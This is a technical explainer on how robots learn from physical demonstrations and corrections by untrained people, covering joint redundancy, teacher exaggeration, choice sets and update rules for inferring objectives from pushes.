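Describing the position and tilt of a robot's hand takes six numbers, but many research arms have seven joints, so the elbow can be in many different positions while the hand stays in the same one. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn note that the actions of two arms with different numbers of joints may not have a simple one-to-one correspondence. During physical guidance, the robot records the movement of all its joints, but the teacher may have intended only the hand's movement.

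In *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn compare simulated arms using two measures. One compares the arms' postures joint by joint, and the other compares the movements of their tips. Two arms can match perfectly in tip movement but badly in posture, and the authors warn that the choice of measure can drastically change an imitator's behaviour.

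This could spoil a learned motion. Suppose an arm with two 40-centimetre links moves in a plane, and its hand has to reach a point 60 centimetres straight ahead of the shoulder. The elbow can be about 26 centimetres to the left or right of the line between shoulder and hand. If one demonstration uses the left posture and another the right, the hand ends up in the same place, and the teacher may not notice the difference. But if the robot averages the joint angles, the two bends cancel and the arm straightens. The hand is then 80 centimetres from the shoulder, 20 centimetres past its target. Small differences in elbow posture cause much smaller errors.

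Learning the path of the hand and calculating the joint angles afterwards avoids this error but discards the elbow's position. If the person had lifted the elbow to clear a shelf, the robot might hit the shelf. Somebody has to decide whether the person intended the elbow's position, because the joint angles alone do not show this.

Untrained teachers are unlikely to make that decision easy. Calinon notes that a person can control only a limited number of joints by hand, and *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* lists this limit, along with the mass a person can move, as the method's main drawback. In the cleaning study by Aliasghari and colleagues, the least successful students barely touched the robot's upper arm. Praveena and colleagues cite a 2013 user study of arms with spare joints, by Wrede and colleagues, among studies in which people preferred hand guidance to tools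 such as joysticks, but people can like guiding an arm and still ignore its elbow.

### Slowness that the teacher did not want

People guide robots slowly because they have to manage the hand's position, its tilt and the gripper at once. They also tend to stop at the object to avoid knocking it over. The recording includes this slow movement and these pauses, whether or not the teacher wanted them.

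Mészáros and colleagues measured this in 2021 at Delft University of Technology, with ten people aged 23 to 28 whose experience with robots varied. After half an hour of familiarisation, each taught a robot to pick up an object and put it down, aiming to get the finished motion under four seconds. In one trial they guided the arm at a comfortable speed, which took 13 seconds on average. They then watched the robot perform the task and adjusted its speed and path with a gamepad. After an average of 19 rounds of this, the robot took 3.4 seconds.

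In a separate trial, the same people tried to guide the arm fast. The quickest demonstration took 3.9 seconds, but most took more than 5 and the average was 8.6. Corrections then cut the robot's time to 2.8 seconds in about nine rounds. All ten people taught the task successfully in the comfortable trial, though one missed the four-second target, and nine succeeded in the fast trial. The participants evidently wanted and could recognise a motion that they could not produce by hand. They made all the corrections with a gamepad, so the experiment does not show that people could have fixed the speed by pushing the arm.

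Pauses can do more damage than general slowness. The robot in this study learned how far to move next from each position, without reference to time. Where the teacher had waited for the gripper to close, the recorded movement was close to zero, so the robot could stop there and not start again. The participants had to correct the pauses as well as the speed.

Some of the slowness in a demonstration is useful, so playing the whole thing back faster is not a solution. A hand that reaches the object at full speed can knock it over. Slow motion can also hide delays in the robot. The gripper took between 0.56 and 1.54 seconds to close after a command, which hardly matters if the hand is waiting at the object. At 20 centimetres a second, the hand would travel between 11 and 31 centimetres in that time. The researchers therefore had to adjust the gripper's timing whenever they made the arm faster.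 Their method learns a separate speed factor for each part of the path, so a person can speed up the journey and leave the approach slow.

A robot that infers an objective can make the same mistake in another way. If speed is one of its features, it will compare the 13-second demonstration with the 3-second motion the robot could have made and infer that the person prefers to go slowly. In principle the Boltzmann model can avoid this, since it compares the demonstration only with motions the person could have made. The designer would have to leave out motions too fast to guide by hand. But that limit differs from person to person. Among those who completed the fast trial, the demonstrations took from 3.9 to 14.9 seconds.

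## What do people assume the robot already understands?

Slow movement can mislead a robot even when the teacher makes no slip, and so can the teacher's assumptions about the robot. People may exaggerate a movement to make a point, misjudge how the arm will move, settle for the best motion they can manage, or stop after a few similar examples. Such assumptions are part of the teacher's mental model, their working idea of how the robot moves and learns. According to *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), the accuracy of this model significantly influences how well learning from demonstration works.

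### Exaggerating to make a point

Someone showing a child how to carry a full cup might swing it much further from a laptop than they would on their own. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people act differently when they are teaching. They asked people online to move through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points. One group only had to score points. The other group also knew that another person would watch their route, work out from it which colours were safe, and earn them a bonus.

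The two groups, 58 people in all, scored about equally well in the grid but took different routes. People who were showing crossed a greater variety of safe colours and more often returned to squares they had already visited, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for the other group.

Ho and colleagues explain this by starting from the Boltzmann model of a person who is simply doing the task. An observer who sees a motion ξ can use that model to work out P(θ | ξ), the probability of each objective θ. A person who is showing then chooses motions according to

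P_show(ξ | θ) ∝ P(θ | ξ)^α,

where α says how strongly they favour the clearer motions. In other words, a person doing the task prefers motions that score well, and a person showing it prefers motions that leave the observer in little doubt.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the objective more accurately from showing than from doing, but the researchers had barred it from giving any tile colour a positive weight. Without that limit, it might have concluded that someone circling on orange tiles liked orange. Exaggeration could mislead a robot arm similarly. If a person would be happy with the cup 20 centimetres from the laptop but swings it 40 centimetres away for emphasis, the robot learns the right preference too strongly and later makes long detours.

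A robot could try to allow for this by assuming that its teacher is exaggerating. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if that assumption is wrong. The paper calls a person literal if they just do the task and pedagogic if they choose their actions to inform the robot. It calls a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person the robot assumes it is learning from.

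In one example, a robot tries to learn whether walking on grass is allowed by watching a person. It already knows that pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show the robot that it is allowed. Both avoid grass if it is forbidden. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it calculates a two-thirds probability that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it is certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. That certainty may be misplaced if the person was only walking. The opposite mistake does less harm, because a robot that takes a pedagogic person to be literal still leans towards the right answer, but with less confidence than it could have.

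Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds whenever the person and the robot share a payoff U. With H for the human, R for the robot, and subscripts for literal and pedagogic,

U(H_P, R_P) ≥ U(H_P, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_P).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would.

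That middle step assumes that people's attempts to teach do no harm, which is doubtful when someone is holding a robot's arm for the first time. They might pause just before the laptop to draw attention to it, and the robot might learn to stop there. Ho, Cushman and colleagues note that pauses, repetition and exaggeration carry special meaning only if the person and the observer share an understanding of what the person is doing.

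When Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the data from the coloured grid, the literal robot was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people in the teaching group fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot at 90% would still have been more accurate than the literal one.

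A model that predicted people's routes better did not help either. A robot infers an objective by comparing how likely a motion is under each possible objective, and a model can predict motions well overall but still get that comparison wrong.

Taking people literally therefore looks like the safer default. But the participants were moving through a grid on a screen and believed they were teaching a person. People guiding a robot arm by hand may exaggerate less or in different ways.

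### Misjudging how the arm moves

A person can also do exactly what they think will work and be wrong about the physics. Suppose they want the cup to stop 30 centimetres from the laptop, but they underestimate the arm's inertia and brake too late, so the cup stops at 22. A robot that assumes they knew how the arm would move will infer that 22 centimetres is fine.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, keep the Boltzmann model but apply it to what the person expects to happen. The value of taking action a in situation s is

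Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation, R is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there, discounted by γ. Standard methods work out s′ from the real physics. Reddy and colleagues work it out from the person's beliefs, which they estimate beforehand from tasks with known goals. If they know what someone was trying to do, they can attribute a wrong action to a wrong belief.

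They tested this on simulated users who had mixed up the controls of a grid game, so that pressing "left" might move them down. A standard algorithm learned the wrong rewards from these users, but it learned accurate ones when given the estimated beliefs. An algorithm that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together did much worse.

Twelve real people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. When software replaced each action with one that had the effect the player seemed to expect, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. This suggests that people act on mistaken ideas about motion, but the researchers tested only in simulation whether those mistakes would lead a robot to infer the wrong goal.

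A person holding a robot's arm feels its weight and resistance, so they will probably notice such a mistake sooner than someone pressing buttons. But physical corrections may leave more room for error because the robot is pushing too. For example, a person might let go of the arm expecting it to stay where they put it, but it springs back. To use the method of Reddy and colleagues, the robot would first need some movements with known targets, such as bringing the cup to a mark on the table.

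### Doing the best they can

Sometimes a person knows what they want and understands the arm but can't produce the motion. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) study this problem through the person's choice set, the motions they can demonstrate. Robots that use the Boltzmann model usually assume that the person could have shown any motion the arm can make, so they mistake the best motion the person could manage for the one the person wanted.

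In one of their examples, the person cannot avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. Suppose the robot considers only two objectives, keeping the coffee in the cup and pouring it out. It scores a motion by the share of coffee kept under the first objective and by the share spilled under the second. It starts with even odds, β is 5, and the person spills 75%. What the robot infers depends on which motions it thinks were possible:

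| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Probability the person wants to keep the coffee | Probability the person wants to pour it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 8% | 92% |
| 75% or 100% | 78% | 22% |

Both rows show the same demonstration. In the first, the person seems to have passed up three better ways of keeping the coffee, while in the second they did as well as they could.

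The robot does not know the real choice set, so it has to guess. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that guessing too small is safer, assuming that people always choose the best motion available to them. A robot that overestimates what someone can do may become certain of the wrong objective, while one that underestimates it will, at worst, learn nothing. In that worst case, the robot assumes the demonstration was the only possible motion, so every objective explains it equally well.

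Waiting for the person to reveal their limits takes too long. Someone trying to keep a cup upright has little reason to turn it over. If they can only tilt it or flip it, and β is 5, the chance that they flip it even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

The proposed remedy is to generate alternatives that the person could probably have produced. The software makes versions of each demonstration with small random deviations, fewer commands, or commands that change less. It then compares the demonstration only with these versions and the person's other demonstrations. Ten students tested this by controlling a robot arm with a joystick. The robot estimated the objective more accurately than it did with the standard method or with random deviations alone. The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

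Applying the idea to hand guidance would take some work. Adding random deviations to a recorded path is easy, but fewer or steadier commands would have to be translated into something like fewer or steadier pushes, which many arms cannot measure well. The robot can also mistake a deliberate action for an error. If someone tips the cup on purpose to water a plant, and the robot compares this only with worse spills, it will conclude that they were trying to keep the cup upright.

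### Stopping after a few similar examples

Teachers often expect the robot to generalise further than it can. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) proposes two measures of how well someone has taught. Teaching efficacy is the share of required cases that the robot can handle afterwards. Teaching efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. If a robot can pick up 60 of the 100 plants in a tray after four demonstrations, efficacy is 60% and efficiency is 15% per demonstration.

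Their participants guided real robot arms by hand and had no background in robotics or machine learning. In the first experiment, 30 people taught a small arm to move through a maze to a goal from anywhere in a starting area. Without feedback, they tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven taught the task reasonably well. When a screen showed which of 140 starting points the robot could now handle, everyone came close to full coverage, and median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. The round without feedback seems to have always come first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

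In the second experiment, 36 people at a plant-growing business taught a larger arm to take plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Each of four groups had nine people, who taught the task three times for up to 15 minutes. The table shows average efficiency, the number of demonstrations that added little or nothing, and the number of plants the robot still could not handle.

| Feedback during teaching | Efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants not covered |
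|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Robot repeats the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Teacher chooses which plants the robot tries | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Robot tries the four corner plants and the centre one | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Trying the corners and the centre gave by far the highest efficiency, with a statistically significant difference from each of the other groups, but it also left the most plants uncovered. If the counts include all 27 sessions in each group, the robot could not handle 31% of the plants after this feedback, compared with 18% after none. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so the five tests added about two minutes after every demonstration and left time for only about six demonstrations in a session. The first few demonstrations usually teach a robot the most, so a group that gives only a few will look efficient partly for that reason. The feedback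 probably helped people choose more useful examples, but it does not seem to have produced a more capable robot within 15 minutes.

Sena and Howard's robots learned motions, but a robot that infers an objective has a related problem, because a narrow set of examples can fit several explanations. Suppose the laptop is at the left edge of the table in every demonstration. The cup's distance from the laptop and its distance from that edge rise and fall together, so only the sum of their weights affects the score. The robot cannot tell which distance the person cared about until somebody moves the laptop.

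Teachers might also cover more cases by dividing a task into parts that the robot can reuse. In the supermarket study by Ajanović and colleagues, fewer trials contained an error when people taught in segments. But a segment without errors may still not be reusable. Someone might end "pick up the carton" with the arm already halfway to the shelf, and that segment would be no use for putting the carton in a bag. The error counts therefore don't show whether untrained people can choose good places to divide a task.

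### Telling teachers what the robot has learned

The plant experiment suggests that the kind of feedback matters. Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration did little to improve efficiency, but nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant. That mistake happened three or four times in each of the other groups. Letting teachers choose the tests barely helped either. Sena and Howard conclude that, without training, novices cannot be expected to know how to test generalisation.

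Telling people what the robot is uncertain about may work better than showing them how it does the task. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug, starting from earlier demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as distance from the laptop. Before giving three more demonstrations, participants got no information, watched the robot do the task, or received a sentence naming the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers then scored the robot's chosen motions on a scale from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. The score rose by 0.021 when participants received the sentence, but fell by 0.016 when they watched the robot and by 0.018 when they got no information.

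Participants knew all four goals of the task, and the researchers reminded them of these before each condition. But they did not know which goal the robot had missed, and they did not seem able to tell from watching it.

The changes are small, though, and they don't come from better teaching alone. After the explanation, the learning algorithm also weighted people's demonstrations on the assumption that they had concentrated on the named feature. The researchers made sure the explanation always named the right feature, but a robot working by itself could name the wrong one.

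### Saying what the motion leaves out

People can also tell the robot what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations, which show how to do a task, with spoken or written instructions about what is important. A large language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each of the 19 numbers describing the scene as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the software adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers and penalises the learned objective if its score changes. In simulation, a method that used the same instructions without this step needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well.

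Real instructions are often vague. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the detour was avoiding. It found the intended instruction 76% of the time. This could go wrong with untrained teachers, whose detours may just be clumsy. In the real-robot test, two experts guided the arm by hand for all 1,200 demonstrations, so the results don't show how often the model would treat a clumsy curve as a preference.

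Language also depends on the person and the robot perceiving the same things. In a teaching game in *Show or Tell?*, differences in perception affected teaching by language more than by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. Such differences are normal in physical guidance. "Go around the steam" would fully explain the detour near the kettle to another person, but a robot that cannot detect steam cannot connect the word to anything it measures.

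## How does a careless push become a wrong objective?

A person who pushes the robot's arm down to bring the cup nearer the table may accidentally tilt the cup too, and the robot can wrongly infer that they wanted both changes. Losey and colleagues developed a method for learning from such pushes in papers from 2017 and 2018, which they combined in 2021. Researchers still build on this method or compare their own with it. Its calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

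### From a force to new weights

Most robots that people can safely push treat the push as a disturbance and return to their plan as soon as the person lets go. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the objective behind the plan is wrong. In their model, the person wants a motion that scores well but would also like to push as little as possible. The reward at each moment is

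r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²,

where φ is the list of features at that moment, u is the turning force the person adds at the joints, and λ says how much they dislike the effort.

Ideally the robot would keep a probability for every possible set of weights, update them all after each push, and use them all to plan its motion. That takes far too long on a moving arm, so the robot keeps only the most probable set and plans one complete motion at a time. It also never moves just to learn more about what the person wants. These shortcuts seem to do little harm in simple cases. In a simulation with only two possible weights, the robot's regret, the score it lost compared with the ideal motion, was 0.62 on a normalised scale, against 0.55 for a fuller calculation.

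When the person pushes, the robot bends its planned motion ξ_plan into the motion it supposes they intended:

ξ_int = ξ_plan + μA⁻¹U.

Here U contains the push at the present moment and zeros at all others, and μ sets the size of the change. The matrix A ties each point of the motion to its neighbours. Without A, the robot would infer that the person wanted a sudden jump at a single point. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used, the change shrinks steadily towards the start and the goal, which stay fixed. If a push in the middle of the path lowers the cup by 10 centimetres, the intended motion is 5 centimetres lower halfway to either end.

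The same thing happens to an accidental turn of the wrist. If the push tips the cup by 20 degrees, the motion the robot assumes the person intended still tips it by 10 degrees halfway to the goal, even if the person meant to level it immediately. The change is also proportional to the force, so someone who pushes harder than necessary appears to want a bigger change.

The robot then has to relate the intended motion to the weights. It uses a form of the Boltzmann model in which a motion is more likely the better it scores and the less it departs from the plan:

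P(ξ_int | ξ_plan, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_int) − λ‖ξ_int − ξ_plan‖²).

An exact probability would require a sum over every motion the person could have wanted. Losey and colleagues replace this sum with an approximation around the planned motion, which in effect compares the score of the intended motion with the score of the plan. They also assume that the right weights are probably close to the ones the robot already has, with a variance of α. After one push, the most probable weights are those that maximise

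θ·(Φ(ξ_int) − Φ(ξ_plan)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α.

The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_int) − Φ(ξ_plan)).

The robot raises a feature's weight if the intended motion has more of that feature than the planned motion, and lowers it if the intended motion has less. The learning rate, α, sets how far the weights move. The robot then plans a new motion with the new weights and continues the task.

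This rule treats changes the person intended the same as changes they didn't. Losey and colleagues call the result unintended learning. The robot also repeats the update at every timestep of the push, so holding on longer counts as more evidence. People tend to hold on too long, as Ajanović and colleagues saw in their supermarket task.

### Updating one feature at a time

To reduce unintended learning, Losey and colleagues assume that the person is trying to change only one feature at a time. The person can lower the cup now and level it a second later, but the robot has to decide which feature each push is meant to change.

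The robot could work out how its best motion would change if it altered each weight alone, and see which change looks most like the push. This again takes too long, so the researchers assume that altering a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then scales the features to comparable ranges, finds the one that the push changed most, and updates only that feature's weight.

Suppose the robot has two features, closeness to the table and cup tilt. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.5. The person wants the cup lower and has no wish to tilt it, so the right weight for tilt is 0 or less. They push twice, and the second push is clumsier.

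| Push | Change in closeness and tilt | Weights if the robot updates both | Weights if it updates only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.20, 0.10) | (0.20, 0) |
| Second | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.20, 0.15) |

The restricted rule learns the intended correction from the first push and filters out the slip. But the second push changes the tilt more than the height, so the rule updates the wrong feature. Its tilt weight, 0.15, is still better than the full rule's 0.25, but its weight on closeness stays at 0.20 instead of 0.25 because the rule discards the intended part of the push. If the person had given only the clumsy second push, the restricted rule would have learned only the mistake.

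### How errors build up

The two pushes in the example went wrong by different amounts. Suppose each push adds an unintended change in tilt, made up of a constant part b and a random part with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the robot updates every weight and the random parts are independent, then after n pushes the constant part has shifted the tilt weight by αnb, and the random parts have added an error with standard deviation ασ√n. The table uses α = 0.5, b = 0.1 and σ = 0.2.

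| Number of pushes | Systematic error in the weight | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Random slips partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of pushes. Systematic slips add up in proportion to the number of pushes. Here each systematic slip is half the size of a typical random one, so the two totals are equal after four pushes. The total correction the person intends also grows in proportion to the number of pushes, so random error shrinks relative to it while systematic error remains a constant fraction of it.

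Wobbles to either side both count as tilt, so they add to the systematic error. Updating one feature at a time handles this error well if it is small, because the tilt weight never changes if every push changes the height more than the tilt. But if the tilt usually changes more, updating only one feature makes things worse.

The calculation assumes that the person makes the same mistake a hundred times and never reacts to its effects. In practice, they would probably notice the cup tipping as they watched the robot's new motion, and could push it level again, which someone giving a single demonstration can't do. But this takes extra work, and it only helps with mistakes they notice.

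### Simulated and real corrections

Losey and colleagues compared the two rules on a simulated robot carrying a cup in two dimensions. The simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table and did not care how close it came to their body. This person intervened whenever the robot strayed too far from the motion they wanted. When the pushes were perfect, the robot learned the right weights under both rules.

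The researchers then made the pushes noisy and biased towards the person's body. On average, the person now corrected the robot on 5.24 timesteps if it updated every weight, but on 3.56 if it updated one at a time. When the robot updated every weight, it learned from early pushes that the person wanted the cup close to them, and the person had to use later pushes to undo this. The test suited updating one weight at a time, since only one weight needed to change.

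In the two experiments that followed, real people pushed a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. The first compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that gave way and then returned to its plan. Ten people corrected the robot in three tasks: keeping the cup upright, carrying it lower, and keeping it away from a laptop. When the robot learned, they used less force, spent less time pushing, and got a motion closer to the right one. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the robot that did not learn.

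Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable, though. One said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". The experiment also could not show unintended learning between features, because the robot had only one weight to learn in each task. It could still change that weight by the wrong amount.

In the second experiment, the robot had to learn two weights, one for the cup's orientation and one for its distance from the table. Twelve people took part, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot started one task with only the table weight wrong and the other with both weights wrong. The researchers showed everyone the desired motion and explained how each version of the robot learned, but did not tell them to correct one feature at a time.

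When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time produced final weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the table weight was wrong, the restricted rule did better on the cup's orientation, which had been right to begin with, but worse on the distance from the table, the one thing people were trying to fix. The invented example shows how this could happen, because the restricted rule discards the intended part of any push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it. Losey and colleagues suggest that the restriction is more useful for more complex teaching tasks.

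The restricted rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they knew which rule the robot was using, so their ratings may partly reflect their expectations. Although the restricted rule reduced the number of corrections needed in simulation, it did not significantly change how hard or how long participants pushed.

Both experiments gave people a target motion. This let the researchers measure errors in what the robot learned, but it meant participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The second experiment had only one participant without a technical background, so it can't show whether such people would find the explanation of the two rules as useful as the others did.

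### Keeping track of uncertainty

The update rule produces a single set of weights with no indication of how reliable each one is. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give the example of a laptop standing near a table. A person pushes the robot's coffee away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the table. The robot learns to avoid both, though the person may not have minded it crossing the table.

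Their solution replaces the fixed learning rate α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The robot treats the features of each corrected motion as a noisy measurement of what the person wants. Alongside the weights it keeps a matrix P, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights go together. The update has the same form as before,

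θ_new = θ_old + K(Φ(ξ_int) − Φ(ξ_plan)),

but the gain K now depends on P and on how noisy the robot expects corrections to be. It moves a weight a long way when the weight is uncertain and the correction is informative.

In the simplest case, there is one weight, the feature total of the best motion equals that weight, and the starting uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 1. The gain is 1/2 for the first push, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. This makes the estimate a running average that counts the robot's initial guess as one measurement. Random slips average out, whereas under the fixed rate they would keep moving the weight. A consistent slip does not average out, and the robot becomes increasingly certain of the wrong weight.

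The robot can use its uncertainty both during teaching and afterwards. While the person is still available, it can start from a different place, or practise in a virtual scene with the laptop moved, so that the next correction reveals more about the table. Once the person has gone, it can consider weights one standard deviation above and below its estimates and plan for the worst of them. A robot that is unsure about the table would then go round it. This caution will annoy someone who wanted the robot to take the short way across.

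In simulations with 48 arrangements of the robot, laptop and table, the Kalman filter learned faster than the original update rule, even though the researchers set that rule's learning rate to match the filter's average gain at each step. Choosing informative arrangements helped further. Losey and O'Malley call the simulated person biased because each correction moved only the point of the path with the largest error. This breaks the filter's assumptions about noise, but the correction always moved that point towards where it should have been, so the simulation did not test accidental tilts.

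### Pushes that belong together

Sometimes a push makes one thing worse because the person plans to fix it with the next push. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, studied this with two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag between them. The arms were heading for the wrong side of the table, and people could push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm towards the correct side squeezed or stretched the bag until they moved the other arm too. A robot that learns from each push separately will infer from the first that the person cares little what happens to the bag.

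Li and colleagues score the whole series of pushes together. For K pushes with forces u₁ to u_K, which bend the motion into ξ₁ to ξ_K, the score under weights θ is

D(θ) = Σ d^(K−k) R(ξ_k; θ) − c Σ‖u_k‖²,

where both sums run over the pushes. The number d reduces the influence of earlier motions, and c says how much the person dislikes effort. The robot compares this score with the best that anyone could have achieved with K pushes if θ were the true objective. If the best possible series would also have squeezed the bag for a moment, then the squeezing says little about what the person wants.

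Finding the best possible series is slow because the robot has to consider both when and how to push. It therefore does this in advance for a set of candidate objectives and only makes a quick comparison during the task.

Nine people each corrected the two arms in five trials, and the robot had to identify the right objective out of three candidates. It succeeded in 82% of trials when it considered the pushes together, but in only 31% when it treated them separately, about the same as the 33% expected from random guessing. Comparing just the final motion with the original plan gave 53%, but the robot could only do this once the task was over.

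The task was designed so that nobody could correct it with a single push. In a simpler online test with one robot, the final motion was about as informative as the whole series. Choosing among three objectives is also much easier than finding a weight for every feature. But the same problem can arise with an ordinary robot arm. Someone might have to swing the elbow out before they can lower the hand, and a robot that learned only from the swing would learn the wrong objective.

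### When people push and when they don't

These methods all assume that people push because the robot is doing something wrong. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people from a university community. Each supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could take hold of it at any time. The researchers said the robot was learning, but it followed a script. It would have succeeded on its own in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half.

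People corrected the better robot unnecessarily in 9.8% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse robot. They failed to correct the worse robot in 11.3% of the trials in which it was going to fail, compared with 2.8% for the better one. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Whether someone pushes the robot therefore does not always show whether its plan was wrong.

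The study also found some evidence that people trade effort against precision. Those who applied more force over time tended to leave the gripper closer to the correct position and angle, but the relationship was weak. Force is therefore only a rough guide for a robot that treats a harder push as a bigger change in preference.

Later work uses the timing of corrections as extra evidence. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing the same kind of task. They combined when someone intervened with where they took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. For corrections in the first 90% of the motion, the combination predicted the person's goal better than either timing or position alone. Many people waited until the very end, though, and the combination did worse than position alone when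 those corrections were included. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because most people released the gripper close to the goal.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume only that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, not that it is the best possible. They also assume that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before they stepped in. They trained models on 876 of the corrections to infer the goal. Comparing the corrected and planned motions moment by moment gave an average error of 0.07, against 0.70 for comparing them as wholes, on a measure where 0 is perfect.

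This suggests that the feature totals in Losey and colleagues' update rule may discard useful information. But both figures come from a flexible scoring function. Both comparisons did badly, at 1.57 and 1.70, with a weighted sum of features like the one in the update rule. The features described how directly and consistently the arm moved towards a goal, so the result may not carry over to a tilted cup. Both timing papers analysed recorded corrections and did not test whether a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections.

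### Pushing and speaking at once

The most direct way to find out which part of a push was intentional is for the person to say so. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, add speech to the update rule. When someone pushes and says "closer to the table", a language model receives the words together with the changes in the features. It marks the features that the words are about, suggests a change sᵢ to each weight, and says how confident it is. With a little rearranging, the new rule for each weight is

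θᵢ,new = θᵢ,old + [pᵢ / (pᵢ + vᵢ)] × (vᵢΔΦᵢ + sᵢ),

where ΔΦᵢ is the change in the feature caused by the push. The number pᵢ says how free the weight is to move and is tiny for features that the words are not about. The number vᵢ is large when the language model is unsure of its suggestion. If the words are too vague to help, vᵢ is very large and the rule becomes the original one with pᵢ as the learning rate. If they are precise, vᵢ is close to zero and the weight simply moves by sᵢ.

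The clumsy push in the invented example changed closeness by 0.1 and tilt by 0.3. Suppose both weights start at 0. If p and v are both 0.5 for closeness and the language model suggests a change of 0.3, the weight on closeness becomes 0.175. If p is 0.005 for tilt and the words give no information about it, the weight on tilt becomes only 0.0015. Updating one feature at a time would have given 0 for closeness and 0.15 for tilt, so using the words makes it possible to learn from a correction that that rule would have got completely wrong.

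In a simulated arm task, speech and pushes together reduced the error in the weights from 0.102 to 0.044. Marking the relevant features alone reduced it only to 0.100. Most of the gain came from the changes the language model suggested, and using them without the push in the update worked just as well, at 0.043. The simulated person always spoke accurately, which presumably helped.

Real people gave messier guidance. Fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while speaking, and some gave instructions, such as "move to the right lane", that did not match any of the car's features. One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The combined method still learned significantly better than pushes alone or the language model's suggestions alone, but participants did not find it significantly easier to use.

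None of this work tested untrained people with their hands on a robot. Abi Nader and colleagues gave the non-experts a driving task because controlling an arm takes time to learn. Their only test with a real arm involved twelve expert users and a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves the arm remotely. Recording and interpreting each spoken correction took roughly three to six seconds. In the experiments by Losey and colleagues, the whole motion lasted 15 seconds, so with that delay the arm could be well past the laptop before the system had processed a warning about it. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring the delay below a second.

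Speech can also change the list of features itself. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses spoken or written corrections to add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific, or hide one that is irrelevant. The robot then learns its weights from demonstrations, not from pushes. Without such help, a robot can still change its weights less after a push that none of its features explains well. The method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) does this by lowering the robot's confidence in the push.

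## Can a robot tell a mistake from a preference it cannot represent?

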